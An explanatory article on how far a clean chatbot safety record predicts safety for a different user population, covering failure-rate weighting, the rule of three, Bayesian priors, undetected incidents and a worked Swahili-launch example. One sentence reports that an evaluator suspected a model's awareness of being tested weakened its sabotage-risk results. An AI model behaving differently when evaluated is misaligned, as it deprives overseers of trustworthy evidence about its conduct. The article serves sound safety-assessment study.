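# Does a clean safety record with one group of users predict safety with another?

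## What is a clean safety record, and what can differ between two groups of users?

A clean safety record is a period of use in which nobody recorded a harmful failure. Makers of products from medicines to self-driving cars cite such records when they want to offer a product to new users. For example, a company's chatbot may have held a million conversations without a recorded serious incident, and the company may now plan to enter a market where most people write in another language. It must then judge how well that record predicts safety in the new market. Microsoft faced this problem in 2016, when it had to withdraw its chatbot Tay from Twitter within a day, even though a sister bot had already served millions of people in China.

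An *incident* here is a harmful failure of the kind the safety claim is about, whether or not anyone records it. A period without recorded incidents may therefore still contain several real ones. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, distinguishes a failure from the procedure for deciding whether one occurred, and calls that procedure an "oracle", a term from software testing. An oracle can miss failures and can also classify acceptable answers as failures.

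*Exposure* is the amount of use behind a record, and its size depends on the unit chosen. In Zhao's example, one billing dispute may take several turns of conversation, so a company that counts replies reports a larger number than one that counts disputes, for the same use. The *failure rate* is the probability of an incident per unit of exposure, here per conversation. The *source population* is the group of users the company's record comes from, and the *target population* is the group the claim is now about.

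Two groups of users may see different failure rates from the same chatbot, with the same model and filters, because they use it in different situations. A group's *user mix* is the share of its use that falls into each class of situation. Reliability engineers call this the operational profile.

### The weighted sum

Sort all conversations into classes that do not overlap and leave nothing out. Then:

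overall failure rate = sum over classes of (share of use in the class) × (failure rate within the class)

If p stands for the shares and q for the rates, then Q = p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ + … + pₘqₘ. This is true by arithmetic, so it holds for any product and any way of dividing up its use. Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, use it for systems that shut down nuclear reactors, where each class is a type of emergency and its share is how frequently it arises. Zhao writes the same sum for software in general and treats every possible input as a separate class.

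A small calculation gives a feel for it. Zhao cites an evaluation in which GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, scored 90.9% on one reading-comprehension test and 55.2% on another. Somebody who sends nine questions of the easier kind for every one of the harder kind will get a wrong answer about 13% of the time. Reverse the proportions and the figure is about 41%. The model is the same in both cases. (These are wrong answers and not harms, but the arithmetic does not care.)

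The company's million conversations look like this once somebody sorts them:

| Class of conversation | Number in the record | Share of the record | Share in the new market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday, in English | 979,000 | 97.9% | 8% |
| About a personal crisis, in English | 20,000 | 2% | 2% |
| In Swahili | 1,000 | 0.1% | 90% |

The record covers a million uses of the chatbot, but only a thousand were in Swahili, which will make up nine-tenths of the new use. This shift alone makes the upper bound, the highest failure rate still compatible with the record, many times higher, even though no one has seen the chatbot fail.

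### What can change between the old users and the new

If only the shares change, and the company knows the rate in every class, it can correct the overall rate simply by weighting the old rates by the new shares and adding them up. Machine-learning researchers call this case covariate shift, in which the proportions of inputs change but the relation between an input and its outcome does not. Demographers have made the same correction for about a century under the name standardization, as Pearl and Bareinboim (2014) point out in *External Validity*. In their example, a trial measures the effect of a treatment in each age group in Los Angeles. To predict the effect in New York, where people in the example are older, they weight the age-specific effects by New York's age distribution and call the resulting sum a transport formula.

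They then ask why anyone should believe that the age-specific effects are equal in the two cities. The assumption may be reasonable for age. But suppose the researchers had instead grouped people by language proficiency, which is correlated with age but doesn't change the treatment's effect. A New Yorker and a Los Angeles resident with the same proficiency may differ in age, and they would then respond differently to the treatment. Researchers can't tell from the proficiency data alone whether this has happened; they have to know why the two cities differ.

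The chatbot company should worry about this because its classes are languages. The thousand Swahili conversations in the old market might come mostly from emigrants and language students, while those in the new market will come from a much broader range of people. Reweighting would then apply a rate that the company measured on different people.

The rate within a class can also change when users type the same words, because the consequences differ between users. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) asked three leading models questions about health and money. A fourth model graded the safety of each answer on a seven-point scale, once for a generic user and once given a particular user's profile. Answers that scored 5 ("safe") for the generic user scored 3 ("somewhat unsafe") for highly vulnerable users. Including up to five facts about the user in the question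 raised the lower score only to almost 4.

One of their profiles is a seventeen-year-old girl recovering from anorexia. She asks how someone can lose weight without a gym or an expensive diet plan. The model gives ordinary good advice, which is to eat a little less, move more and weigh yourself regularly. Following this advice could lead her to relapse, and the caution about disordered eating comes only at the end of the answer.

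The size of the drop in Kempermann's scores is somewhat doubtful. No human experts checked the grading model, and its instructions allowed it to take off a point for users with many constraints, so the instructions may account for as much as half of the two-point gap. It is much easier to believe that there was a real drop, and a grader is hardly needed to see it in the diet case.

*Shift Happens* (2021), a paper on adjusting classifiers, calls one kind of change in the relation between inputs and outcomes concept shift. It describes such changes as generally hard to adapt to because the relation has changed in an unknown way. The company could try to keep the arithmetic valid by using finer classes, such as a separate class for diet questions from people recovering from anorexia. An apparent change in the rate within a class would then be treated as a change in the shares of the classes.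 But the company would have to know which users are recovering from anorexia, and it can seldom tell from chat logs.

The company may have no exposure to some classes in the new market. The weighted sum then multiplies a share that used to be zero by a rate for which the company has no data. Weighting is the remedy people usually try first, but Zhao says it cannot replace observations from regions that the sample left out. Whether a class is missing depends partly on how finely the company sorts conversations. If personal crises are as common in the Swahili conversations as in the English ones, about twenty of the thousand Swahili conversations concern a crisis. If the old Swahili users were mainly students practising their grammar, the number could be zero, and the table above would not show it.

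People who want the chatbot to fail choose what to type by looking at what has worked. Zhao notes that the risk from such attackers need not follow the pattern of ordinary use and calls for adversarial tests and worst-case reasoning instead of sampling. The weighted sum still holds on any given day, but its terms no longer vary separately, because a prompt that gets past the filters spreads and shifts use towards the classes where the failure rate is high. Anthropic (2026), the company that makes the Claude models, describes groups that abused those models between December 2025 and August 2026. A record from a market that such groups had no reason to visit contains few of their attempts, so it is weak evidence of what they would try after a launch elsewhere.

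Finally, the monitoring may change while the users and the product stay the same. The *detection rate* is the share of incidents that the monitoring would record. The expected number of recorded incidents per conversation is the sum over classes of share × failure rate × detection rate. If nobody on the review team reads Swahili, the detection rate for Swahili conversations is close to zero, and their record can stay clean even if the failure rate is high. Conversely, a company that hires good Swahili-speaking reviewers for the launch may record its first incidents there and wrongly attribute them to more dangerous users instead of better reviewers.

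An extreme case occurred at Anthropic between May 2025 and April 2026, when about 50,000 contractors had some 133 million exchanges with its models on human-feedback platforms. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the filters against help with biological weapons and the logging of suspicious traffic, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). The log would have shown no suspicious traffic for those eleven months, whatever the contractors did.

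Anthropic later had one of its models search every message the contractors had sent. The search flagged 1,197 transcripts, of which all but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate attack exercises. Staff read the 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. This gives some evidence for a count of zero, and Anthropic could run the search only because the raw transcripts still existed.

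Even good logs don't record harm that happens after the conversation ends. According to the Future of Life Institute's (2025) summary, the European Union's code of practice for AI therefore requires companies that sign it to follow media reports, research papers and incident databases, and to give users and third parties a way to report incidents. These channels are local, so a team that reads the American press will not see a story in a Tanzanian newspaper.

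### Two intuitions about a long record

A long safety record deserves some weight, because a million real conversations include requests that no tester would have thought of, and the new users will get the same model that handled them. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, used this kind of evidence in its review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but not negligible, and said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without major incidents. METR also suspected that the model's awareness of being tested had weakened some of the test results, which makes evidence from ordinary use more valuable. However, METR was judging a model already in wide use, and its review did not address a move to new users.

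Researchers run most studies to apply the results elsewhere, as Pearl and Bareinboim observe, and science would come to a standstill if no results transferred. Anyone who rejects all transfer would also have to discard the record for the old market, because its users next month are never quite the same as last month's.

The opposing intuition is that a safety record applies only to the conditions that produced it. Bishop (2002), in *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile*, counts it among the chief weaknesses of reliability tests that each result holds for only one mix of users. Safety engineers build this restriction into their definitions. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, define a safety case as a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe *for a given context of operation*, though they accept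 field data as one family of evidence for such an argument. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey on robots, extends the restriction to the machine itself, stating that evidence from one body, set of tasks or configuration may not be presumed to remain valid after a material change.

Zhao cites a 1984 study of nine large IBM products in which about a third of the observed faults belonged to a class that caused a failure, on average, once in roughly 5,000 years of use. That rate depends on how IBM's customers used the software at the time. A fault that one group of users almost never triggers can cause failures every day for another group. Over long use, people also tend to notice and fix the faults that existing users trigger often, which leaves the others for new users to encounter.

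The two sides disagree about whether the failure rates of different classes in the weighted sum rise and fall together. Some failures have a cause that all classes share, such as a filter that crashes under heavy load. For these failures, 979,000 English conversations with no reported problem are good evidence about safety for Swahili speakers too. Other failures are specific to one class, such as those of a crisis filter trained almost entirely on English. The English conversations provide almost no evidence about these, so the company has to rely on its thousand Swahili conversations, which are useful only if someone who reads Swahili has checked them.

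## How much does a record of zero incidents show if nothing changes?

Suppose the chatbot company has a record of a million conversations without an incident, and the same people will go on using the same chatbot in the same way. The record can only rule out high failure rates, because a chatbot with a high rate would almost certainly have failed by now. A chatbot that fails once in ten million conversations would still get through a million without an incident nine times out of ten, so the company cannot conclude that the failure rate is zero.

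### The rule of three

Let q be the failure rate per conversation and N the number of conversations. If the conversations are independent of one another, the chance that all N pass without an incident is (1 − q)^N. This chance falls as q rises, and statisticians usually set the upper bound at the rate where it has fallen to 5%:

(1 − q)^N = 0.05

The exact solution is q = 1 − 0.05^(1/N). Taking logarithms of both sides gives N × ln(1 − q) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0. For small q, ln(1 − q) is very nearly −q, so the solution simplifies to q ≈ 3/N. At 99% confidence the right-hand side is ln 0.01 ≈ −4.6, and the bound is 4.6/N. The 3/N approximation is poor for ten conversations, where it gives 30% and the exact bound is 26%, but it is good enough from about thirty.

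In *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (1983), Hanley and Lippman-Hand set out this "rule of three" for doctors. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) retell that article's main example in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*. Radiologists have long used a contrast agent that causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients. A report then describes 167 patients who received a new agent without a reaction. The upper bound on the new agent's risk is 3/167, or 1.8%, which is twelve times the known risk of the old agent. A group of 167 patients given the old agent would also have no reactions about 78% of the time, so the report gives almost no reason to switch.

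When keyhole surgery was booming in the 1990s, some surgeons reported series of operations with no deaths or even no complications. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, reminded surgeons to apply 3/n before believing that a disaster could not happen.

For the company's million conversations, the bound is 3 incidents per million. If the service grows to 500 million conversations a week, that rate would mean 1,500 incidents every week, and the record can't rule this out. A service of that size handles a million conversations in about twenty minutes. The figure of 1,500 is an upper bound, not a forecast. A rate of 0.7 per million would produce a clean record half the time, and would mean about 350 incidents a week.

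### What the formula takes for granted

The formula works if the user mix stays the same, the conversations are independent, the system does not change and somebody notices every failure. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015) wrote *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* for engineers who want to apply the formula without checking these conditions. They would turn down a hypothetical client who wants to run critical software on an operating system with about 100 million logged failure-free hours, several times what the formula requires.

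One of Ladkin and Littlewood's reasons concerns the user mix. Some software has a maintenance mode in which it stops doing its safety job, and a particular combination of inputs switches that mode on. The operating history that a customer receives will usually contain no such inputs, because nobody thinks of maintenance as normal use. If the customer's own equipment occasionally sends that combination, the software will occasionally fail, even though the old and new inputs match in every other respect. Ladkin and Littlewood conclude that the two distributions of inputs must be identical, not just similar.

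For the operating system, they go further and require exactly the logged inputs to occur again. This seems too strict. The formula requires only that past and future conversations come from the same distribution, much as a pollster needs a random sample from the same electorate but doesn't have to interview the same voters twice. Hardly any two conversations are alike, so under the stricter requirement no chatbot could have a useful record. The maintenance mode is still a good warning that a difference too small to show up in a comparison of the two distributions can matter.

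Independence is harder to check. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) uses a model with two numbers, the failure rate and the probability that one failure is directly followed by another. If the two are equal, the trials are independent. If the second number is 1, every trial has the same result as the first. A system with a failure rate of one in 10,000 then has a 99.99% chance of a clean record after ten trials, and the same chance after ten billion. Trials after the first add no evidence, much as a company that sends its chatbot the same prompt a million times learns only about that prompt.

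Salako and Zhao then imagined assessors of a nuclear protection system who are fairly sure that the tests are independent but allow a 5% chance that successes cluster. They calculated the lowest confidence in the system that these beliefs permit, which rises as clean tests accumulate, peaks and then falls towards zero. It falls because even a good system fails eventually if its trials are independent, so an extremely long clean run begins to suggest that something is wrong with the tests. They may all be too easy, or whoever checks them may be unable to recognise a failure. The fall also depends on the harsh assumption that a system whose successes cluster is always a bad one. Preliminary results suggest that it matters much less if the assessor allows some chance that the software has no faults at all.

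In ordinary use, trials depend on each other because the same people keep coming back. Suppose the million conversations came from 20,000 people who had fifty each, and the chatbot has a fault that affects only a few people, perhaps those with a certain illness. If the fault harms an affected person in every conversation, the clean record shows only that none of the 20,000 people was affected. The rule of three then applies to people, so up to 3 in 20,000, or 150 per million, could be affected. Because all their conversations go wrong, the bound per conversation is also 150 per million. If the fault harms an affected person only rarely, that person's fifty conversations are almost as informative as one conversation each with fifty different people.

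In general, suppose K people have m conversations each, and the fault occurs with probability f in each conversation an affected person has. The record then provides as much evidence as K × (1 − (1 − f)^m) / f independent conversations, which is its effective sample size.

| Chance per conversation that the fault strikes an affected person | Effective number of conversations | Upper bound per million conversations |
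|---|---|---|
| 1 (every conversation) | 20,000 | 150 |
| 1 in 10 | 199,000 | 15 |
| 1 in 100 | 790,000 | 3.8 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 976,000 | 3.1 |

A company that doesn't know how its failures cluster can use the number of users instead, which gives the worst case in the first row.

The system also has to stay the same, and chatbots rarely do. If the company replaced the model nine times while it collected its million conversations, the current version may have handled only the last 100,000, in which case the bound for that version is 30 per million. Use can also change a system. Ladkin and Littlewood require every run to start from the same initial state, and they note that even the Linux kernel doesn't meet this requirement, because it leaves part of its memory uncleared to help generate random numbers. A chatbot that remembers earlier conversations is much further from meeting it.

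The rule of three gives 95% confidence for a product that a customer chose before looking at its record, but not for one chosen because its record is clean. Suppose a hundred chatbots all fail at a rate of 3 per million conversations, and each has held a million conversations. About five of them will have clean records by luck. A customer who picks one of those five and applies the rule of three will be 95% confident that its failure rate is below 3 per million, and will be wrong whichever one they pick. Little-used products are more likely to have clean records by luck. A chatbot with the same failure rate but only 10,000 conversations has a clean record 97% of the time.

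How much it matters to choose a chatbot with a clean record depends on the other chatbots on the market. If half of them fail at 0.1 per million and half at 5 per million, about 90% of the safer chatbots will have clean records, compared with fewer than 1% of the others, so choosing one with a clean record is an excellent idea. The customer therefore needs to know how failure rates vary across chatbots, which no single record shows.

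### What the assessor believed beforehand

Bayesian statistics gives this information a place in the calculation. The assessor starts with a prior, a set of probabilities for the possible failure rates, and updates it on the record. The resulting upper bound also means what most people think an upper bound means, which is that the rate is lower with 95% probability. (The 5% in the rule of three is the chance of a clean record if the rate is at the bound, which is not the same thing.)

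Laplace treated every failure rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After N clean trials, the average rate is then 1/(N + 2), which is called the rule of succession, and the bound is about 3/(N + 1). For the million conversations, the average is 1 per million and the bound is 3 per million, practically the same bound as the rule of three gives. The Jeffreys prior, also common, puts more of the probability near 0 and near 1. It gives an average of 0.5 per million and a bound of 1.9 per million.

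Statisticians call both priors "noninformative", but the choice between them matters a great deal when the data contain zero failures, though it would hardly matter with plenty of them. Winkler and colleagues show that priors of this family can lower the bound from the rule-of-three figure to almost zero. Both priors are also strange descriptions of what anyone believes, since before any data they give even odds that the chatbot fails in more than half of its conversations.

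Winkler and colleagues prefer a prior that reflects what assessors already know. For the new contrast agent, they suggest one with an average risk of 0.15%, equal to that of the old agent, and a 95% chance that the risk is below 0.75%. After 167 patients without an incident, the average risk drops to 0.022% and the 95% bound to 0.11%, one-sixteenth of the rule-of-three figure.

That is a surprisingly large drop for a record that the old agent would have matched 78% of the time, and the shape of the prior explains it. The curve fitted to the two judgements puts about two-thirds of its probability on risks below one in a million. A doctor who agreed with both judgements might not expect the curve to treat the new agent as probably harmless or nearly so. The general advice is sound, but two reasonable judgements don't determine a prior, and with zero failures the result can depend mostly on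 the part left unstated.

They also object that a cautious estimate can lead to a risky decision. Casey, the newborn daughter of one of them, was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The rule of three puts the false-positive rate at 3/13,000 at most. If the rate is that high and the disorder affects one baby in 250,000, the chance that Casey was ill is about 1.8%. With a false-positive rate based on the test's record and expert opinion, it is 5.3%, so the cautious rate makes illness look less likely. Adding upper bounds can also overstate the total risk, as *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out. If the company sets a bound of 3 per million for each of five kinds of harm, the total is 15 per million, although a record with no harm of any kind supports a bound of 3 per million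 for all five together.

Engineers who build simple safety systems often hold a belief that none of these priors can express, which is that the software may have no dangerous faults at all. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, start from this belief. Let P be the prior probability of no faults. If there are faults, let the failure rate be r. After a clean record of N trials, the chance that the next M trials are clean too is

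[P + (1 − P)(1 − r)^(N+M)] / [P + (1 − P)(1 − r)^N]

The assessor doesn't know r, so Strigini and Povyakalo use the worst value. It lies between the extremes, because a very high r would have caused incidents already and a very low r does little harm. This is an example of conservative Bayesian inference, in which the assessor states only the beliefs she can defend and takes the worst result compatible with them.

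They warn against filling the gap with Laplace's prior instead. This prior implies that faulty software fails half the time on average, so anyone who accepts it will decide after a few clean trials that the software can't be faulty, even though the prior looks pessimistic. The table gives the chance that the company's chatbot stays clean under four starting beliefs, all updated on the same million clean conversations.

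| Belief before the record | Next million conversations clean | Next 500 million (one week) clean |
|---|---|---|
| Every failure rate equally likely | 50% | 0.2% |
| Jeffreys prior | 71% | 4.5% |
| 50% chance of no faults, otherwise every rate equally likely | over 99.999% | over 99.999% |
| 50% chance of no faults, otherwise the worst case | 83% | 50% |

In the last row, the forecast for a whole week is back at the assessor's initial 50%, because a million conversations are too few to add anything to a forecast over so long a period. The result is only as reliable as that 50%, and it is hard to see who could defend that figure for a chatbot. Strigini and Povyakalo have in mind products simple enough to check in detail or even prove correct, and a language model that answers anything people type is not that simple. They acknowledge that the approach is also fragile, since a single failure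 reduces the probability that the product has no faults to zero. They regard this as an advantage, because engineers do withdraw a supposedly perfect product after its first failure.

### Very low failure rates

Aviation regulators want catastrophic failures to be so rare that nobody expects one in the whole life of an aircraft type, which engineers usually translate as about one in a billion flight hours. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, asked how long it would take to show something like this by testing. Their target was a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight. Such a system fails on average once in ten billion hours, so a tester with one copy should expect to wait 1.14 million years for a single failure. With 10,000 copies running side by side it would take 114 years. (Researchers at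 RAND later did a similar calculation for self-driving cars, in miles.)

Butler and Finelli also considered whether engineers could reach the target faster by finding and fixing bugs and then extrapolating the improvement. In an experiment whose data they used, one program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 as testers removed its bugs. If the trend continued, the program would reach the target after testers removed 23 bugs, but finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years.

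They allow one exception. If a system receives only one input a day in real use and a test takes a tenth of a second, a tester can run the necessary inputs in 1.3 years. They add that somebody must also decide whether each output was right, which often takes much longer than producing it. This is a serious obstacle for chatbots, because judging a large number of answers takes much more work than generating them.

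*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) reaches a similar conclusion using Bayesian reasoning. An assessor who starts without useful prior knowledge and sees a system run for some time without failing can give it only about a 50% chance of running equally long again without failing (the first row of the table above). The paper also reviews other kinds of evidence that engineers offer, such as models of a system's structure and good development practice. It finds that a combination of evidence supports stronger claims than testing alone, but not claims as strong as aviation needs.

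A popular chatbot accumulates exposure much faster than an aircraft does. At 500 million conversations a week, a company would need only six weeks without an incident to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in a billion conversations. But people outside the company care about the number of incidents, which grows with traffic. To show with the same confidence that it should expect less than one incident a year, the company needs three years without an incident at the same traffic. That requirement is the same for any product at any constant level of traffic, and few chatbots go three years without a change.

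The main reply to the 1993 papers is that assessors can combine observation with prior evidence. Strigini and Povyakalo point out that an assessor who is 90% sure that a piece of flight software has no catastrophic faults already meets the regulators' wording, because she does not expect a catastrophe in the life of the fleet. But few people would accept the remaining 10% risk if faulty software would crash one flight in a hundred. About 300 clean flights, or ground trials that reproduce them, are enough to rule out a crash rate that high. Observation is then needed only to rule out high crash rates, and prior evidence supports the rest of the claim.

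This is a good answer if the prior evidence is good. Strigini and Povyakalo concede that data on how often particular development methods produce fault-free software are not widely available. Two years later, Ladkin and Littlewood still held that statistics alone are rarely enough to establish confidence in critical software, and that knowledge of its inner workings is rarely if ever enough either.

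### Incidents that nobody records

All of these calculations count failures, while a company can count only the failures that somebody noticed. Ladkin and Littlewood make perfect detection a condition for using the formula at all, and add that one failure can mask another. No chatbot company meets this condition, but the formula is easy to adjust. If the detection rate is d, the chance of a recorded incident in one conversation is q × d, and the chance of a clean record is (1 − qd)^N. The upper bound becomes

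q ≈ 3 / (N × d)

If only one in five incidents is detected, a million conversations with no recorded incidents are consistent with a true rate of up to 15 per million instead of 3. At that rate, the service with 500 million conversations a week could have 7,500 incidents a week. If incidents are never detected when they happen, the clean record puts no upper limit on the rate.

The company can estimate d, the detection rate, by adding invented incidents to its logs. If reviewers catch 10 out of 50, d is around 20%, provided that the invented incidents are about as easy to spot as real ones. If they catch none out of 20, d could be anything from zero to 14%, by the same reasoning that gives the rule of three. The company can also pay people to read a random sample carefully. If 10,000 conversations are clean and the readers miss nothing, the upper bound on the incident rate is 300 per million.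 A million conversations under weak monitoring give a better bound only if the monitoring catches more than 1% of incidents, and a company can't be sure of that if it has never measured its detection rate.

A lack of reviewers who read Swahili is only one reason the detection rate can differ between groups of users. Many incidents come to light only because a user complains, and users need a complaint form they can read and some belief that complaining is worth the trouble. Classifiers, which are programs that flag suspicious text, may not exist for a given language, and automated graders make more mistakes in some languages than in others. When harm appears months after a conversation, the company will probably hear of it only if a doctor or relative connects the two and knows whom to tell.

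Social media companies have had this problem for longer than chatbot companies. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former product manager at Facebook, disclosed thousands of the company's internal documents. One contained an estimate that Facebook acted on as little as 3 to 5% of the hate speech on its platform. Politico reported from the documents that in Afghanistan the company took down less than 1% of hate speech and employed few people who spoke the local languages. Facebook may have noticed posts that it left up, so these figures are not quite detection rates. If they are treated as rough detection rates, the upper bound becomes 20 to 33 times as high for the platform as a whole and more than 100 times as high for Afghanistan.

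The less closely monitored group isn't always the poorer one. Meta, Facebook's parent company, asked the consultancy Business for Social Responsibility to examine how it had moderated posts during the fighting in Israel and Gaza in May 2021. The consultancy reported in 2022 that Meta's systems had detected potentially violating posts in Arabic at a much higher rate than in Hebrew. Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but none in Hebrew, so anyone who compared the raw counts would have overestimated the difference between the two groups of users.

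The European Union's Digital Services Act has since required very large platforms to publish how many moderators they have for each official EU language and how accurate their automated moderation is in each. These figures help, but a system can be accurate on the posts it flags and still miss many harmful ones. The requirement also doesn't cover Swahili. If the company's thousand Swahili conversations are clean and a careful Swahili speaker has read them all, up to 0.3% of such conversations could still end in an incident. If the review detects only a fifth of incidents, that upper limit rises to 1.5%.

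Records can also be incomplete when a company counts its failures correctly but doesn't note their type. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied this for a monitor in a self-driving car that repeatedly decides whether to allow a planned movement. The monitor can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a danger. Their assessor is 90% confident beforehand that it fails less than once in about nine billion decisions, and wants to reach 95% confidence in an upper bound on its failure rate. As long as there are no failures, it makes no difference whether the log would have recorded their type.

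Then the monitor fails once, after about 900 billion clean decisions. An assessor who knows only that there was a failure can regain 95% confidence after about ten billion more clean decisions. An assessor who also knows whether it was a false alarm or a missed danger needs about ten trillion, a thousand times as many, even though both reason as cautiously as their information allows. This is because a good monitor might fail almost exclusively by raising false alarms. If so, a missed danger is strong evidence that this monitor is not a good one, and an assessor who knows only that there was one failure doesn't have to allow for that possibility.

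In a harsher version, the assessor cannot rule out that a good monitor *never* fails in one of the two ways, and then no amount of operation without incidents restores her confidence. This result probably reflects worst-case reasoning more than anything about cars, since she has to take seriously the possibility that a good monitor never has the failure she has just seen. The thousandfold gap is more troubling because it rests on milder assumptions.

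For a chatbot, the two types might be a missed suicide threat and a dangerous instruction. An assessor who has only a total can stay cautious by calculating the confidence for every possible split between the types and reporting the lowest. Salako and Muhammad prove that this is safe, provided the total is right.

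## What happens to the bound when the mix of users changes?

Engineers tested the computer-based protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England in 5,000 simulated emergencies, to support a claim that it fails no more than once in a thousand emergencies. Tests like these give a simple upper bound on the failure rate only if real emergencies come in the same proportions as the simulated ones. Bishop and Povyakalo describe the case and work out how the bound changes when the proportions differ. Their method also applies to the chatbot company.

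### Why the worst class sets the bound

Suppose the record contains n₁ clean trials in the first class, n₂ in the second and so on, N in all. Nobody knows the failure rates q₁, q₂ and so on. If the trials are independent, the chance of a record without failures is

(1 − q₁)^n₁ × (1 − q₂)^n₂ × … × (1 − qₘ)^nₘ

As with the rule of three, the assessor keeps every combination of rates for which this chance is at least 5%. She then finds the one with the highest overall rate, p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ + … + pₘqₘ, under the new shares.

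Taking logarithms, and simplifying as before, turns the 5% condition into

n₁q₁ + n₂q₂ + … + nₘqₘ ≤ ln(1/0.05) ≈ 3.0

The left-hand side is the number of incidents to expect in a record of this size. A clean record therefore leaves room for three expected incidents, and the assessor has to work out in which class they would matter most to the new users. Raising the failure rate in class i uses up this room in proportion to nᵢ and raises the new overall rate in proportion to pᵢ. The worst place is the class with the most new use per old trial, so she puts all three there:

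upper bound ≈ (largest pᵢ/nᵢ) × 3.0

If the user mix stays the same, every pᵢ/nᵢ equals 1/N and the formula reduces to the rule of three. Otherwise the bound is multiplied by the *scale factor*, which is the largest ratio of new share to old share among the classes. The scale factor is the same at every confidence level.

If no class grows to more than S times its old share, the overall failure rate cannot grow to more than S times its old value, whatever the failure rates in the classes are. Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2012), in *Multiple Source Adaptation and the Rényi Divergence*, prove a family of such limits for the errors of machine-learning models, and this limit is the extreme case. The overall rate reaches it if all failures occur in the class that grew most. The assessor can't rule this out from a clean record, which has no failures to show where they occur.

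Real failure rates may be much more even. GPT-4o's error rate depended heavily on the mix of two reading tests, as calculated earlier, but *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) found that the reliability of Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 stayed fairly stable under the same changes. However, this comparison was possible only because both models had given wrong answers on these tests.

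Bishop and Povyakalo's example has 3,000 clean tests in five classes, which give a bound of 1 per thousand if use matches the tests. The smallest class had six tests, or 0.2% of the total. If this class grows to 10.2% of use and the largest class shrinks by the same amount, the scale factor is 51 and the approximate bound rises to 51 per thousand. The exact bound is 40 per thousand, even though almost 90% of the new use still falls into classes with hundreds of clean tests each.

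The approximation is too high here because there are only six tests. Three expected incidents in six tests mean a failure rate of 50%, and a system that bad would pass all six less than 2% of the time. The exact limit is 39%, the failure rate at which the chance of passing all six is 5%. The approximation always overestimates, but only slightly when the worst class has hundreds of trials. If the worst class has fewer than three trials (five at 99% confidence), it would need a failure rate above 100% to account for all the expected incidents that the bound allows. The assessor then sets its rate to 100% and assigns the remaining expected incidents to the class with the next highest ratio.

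### The chatbot's bound in the new market

The company can now finish the calculation for its own record.

| Class of conversation | Clean conversations | New share | New share ÷ old share | Highest overall rate if only this class fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday, in English | 979,000 | 8% | 0.08 | 0.2 per million |
| About a personal crisis, in English | 20,000 | 2% | 1 | 3 per million |
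| In Swahili | 1,000 | 90% | 900 | 2,700 per million |

The scale factor is 900, so the bound rises from 3 to 2,700 incidents per million conversations. If people in the new market hold a million conversations a week, the record is consistent with up to 2,700 incidents a week there, compared with at most three expected from the same amount of use by the old users.

Bishop and Povyakalo describe the loss as a smaller number of "relevant" trials. Dividing the million by 900 leaves about 1,100 conversations in the proportions of the new market: all 1,000 in Swahili, 89 everyday ones in English and 22 about a crisis. The other 998,900 English conversations don't lower the bound. In 1992, another group of researchers had proposed discarding tests that don't fit the new use, and Bishop and Povyakalo supply the formal justification that proposal lacked.

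Missed incidents weaken the record further. If reviewers catch only one in five Swahili incidents, the thousand conversations count as 200 and the bound is 13.5 per thousand.

If a class has no trials, the record can't rule out a failure rate of 100%, so the bound must include the class's entire share of use. Suppose 2% of the Swahili conversations in the new market will concern a personal crisis, which is 1.8% of all use there. If the old record contains twenty such conversations, the bound stays at 2.7 per thousand. If the old Swahili users were students who never mentioned a crisis, the bound rises to about 21 per thousand, which is 18 for the crisis conversations plus a little for the rest of the Swahili use. The company can lower the bound by collecting trials in the missing class or by having the chatbot pass such conversations to a person.

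These calculations assume the new shares are known, but before a launch they are forecasts. An error in Swahili's share hardly matters, since the scale factor is 900 if Swahili makes up 90% of the new use and 800 if it makes up 80%. Errors about rare classes matter far more. Bishop and Povyakalo give the example of a demand that engineers expect once in a million demands but that could occur once in ten thousand, which would raise the bound about a hundredfold. If a class with ten conversations in the chatbot's old record turned out to be 2% of the new use, it would replace Swahili as the worst class and raise the bound to about 5 per thousand.

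The company could run a small pilot to estimate the shares. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026), a paper on systems made of several language models, estimates the user mix from a usage log. It fixes the total weight of the prior but not how that weight is spread over the classes, which gives a range for each share. If the prior is worth two conversations and a pilot of a hundred conversations has none in the rare class, the estimated share of that class is between zero and 2%, so the pilot would not have excluded the case above.

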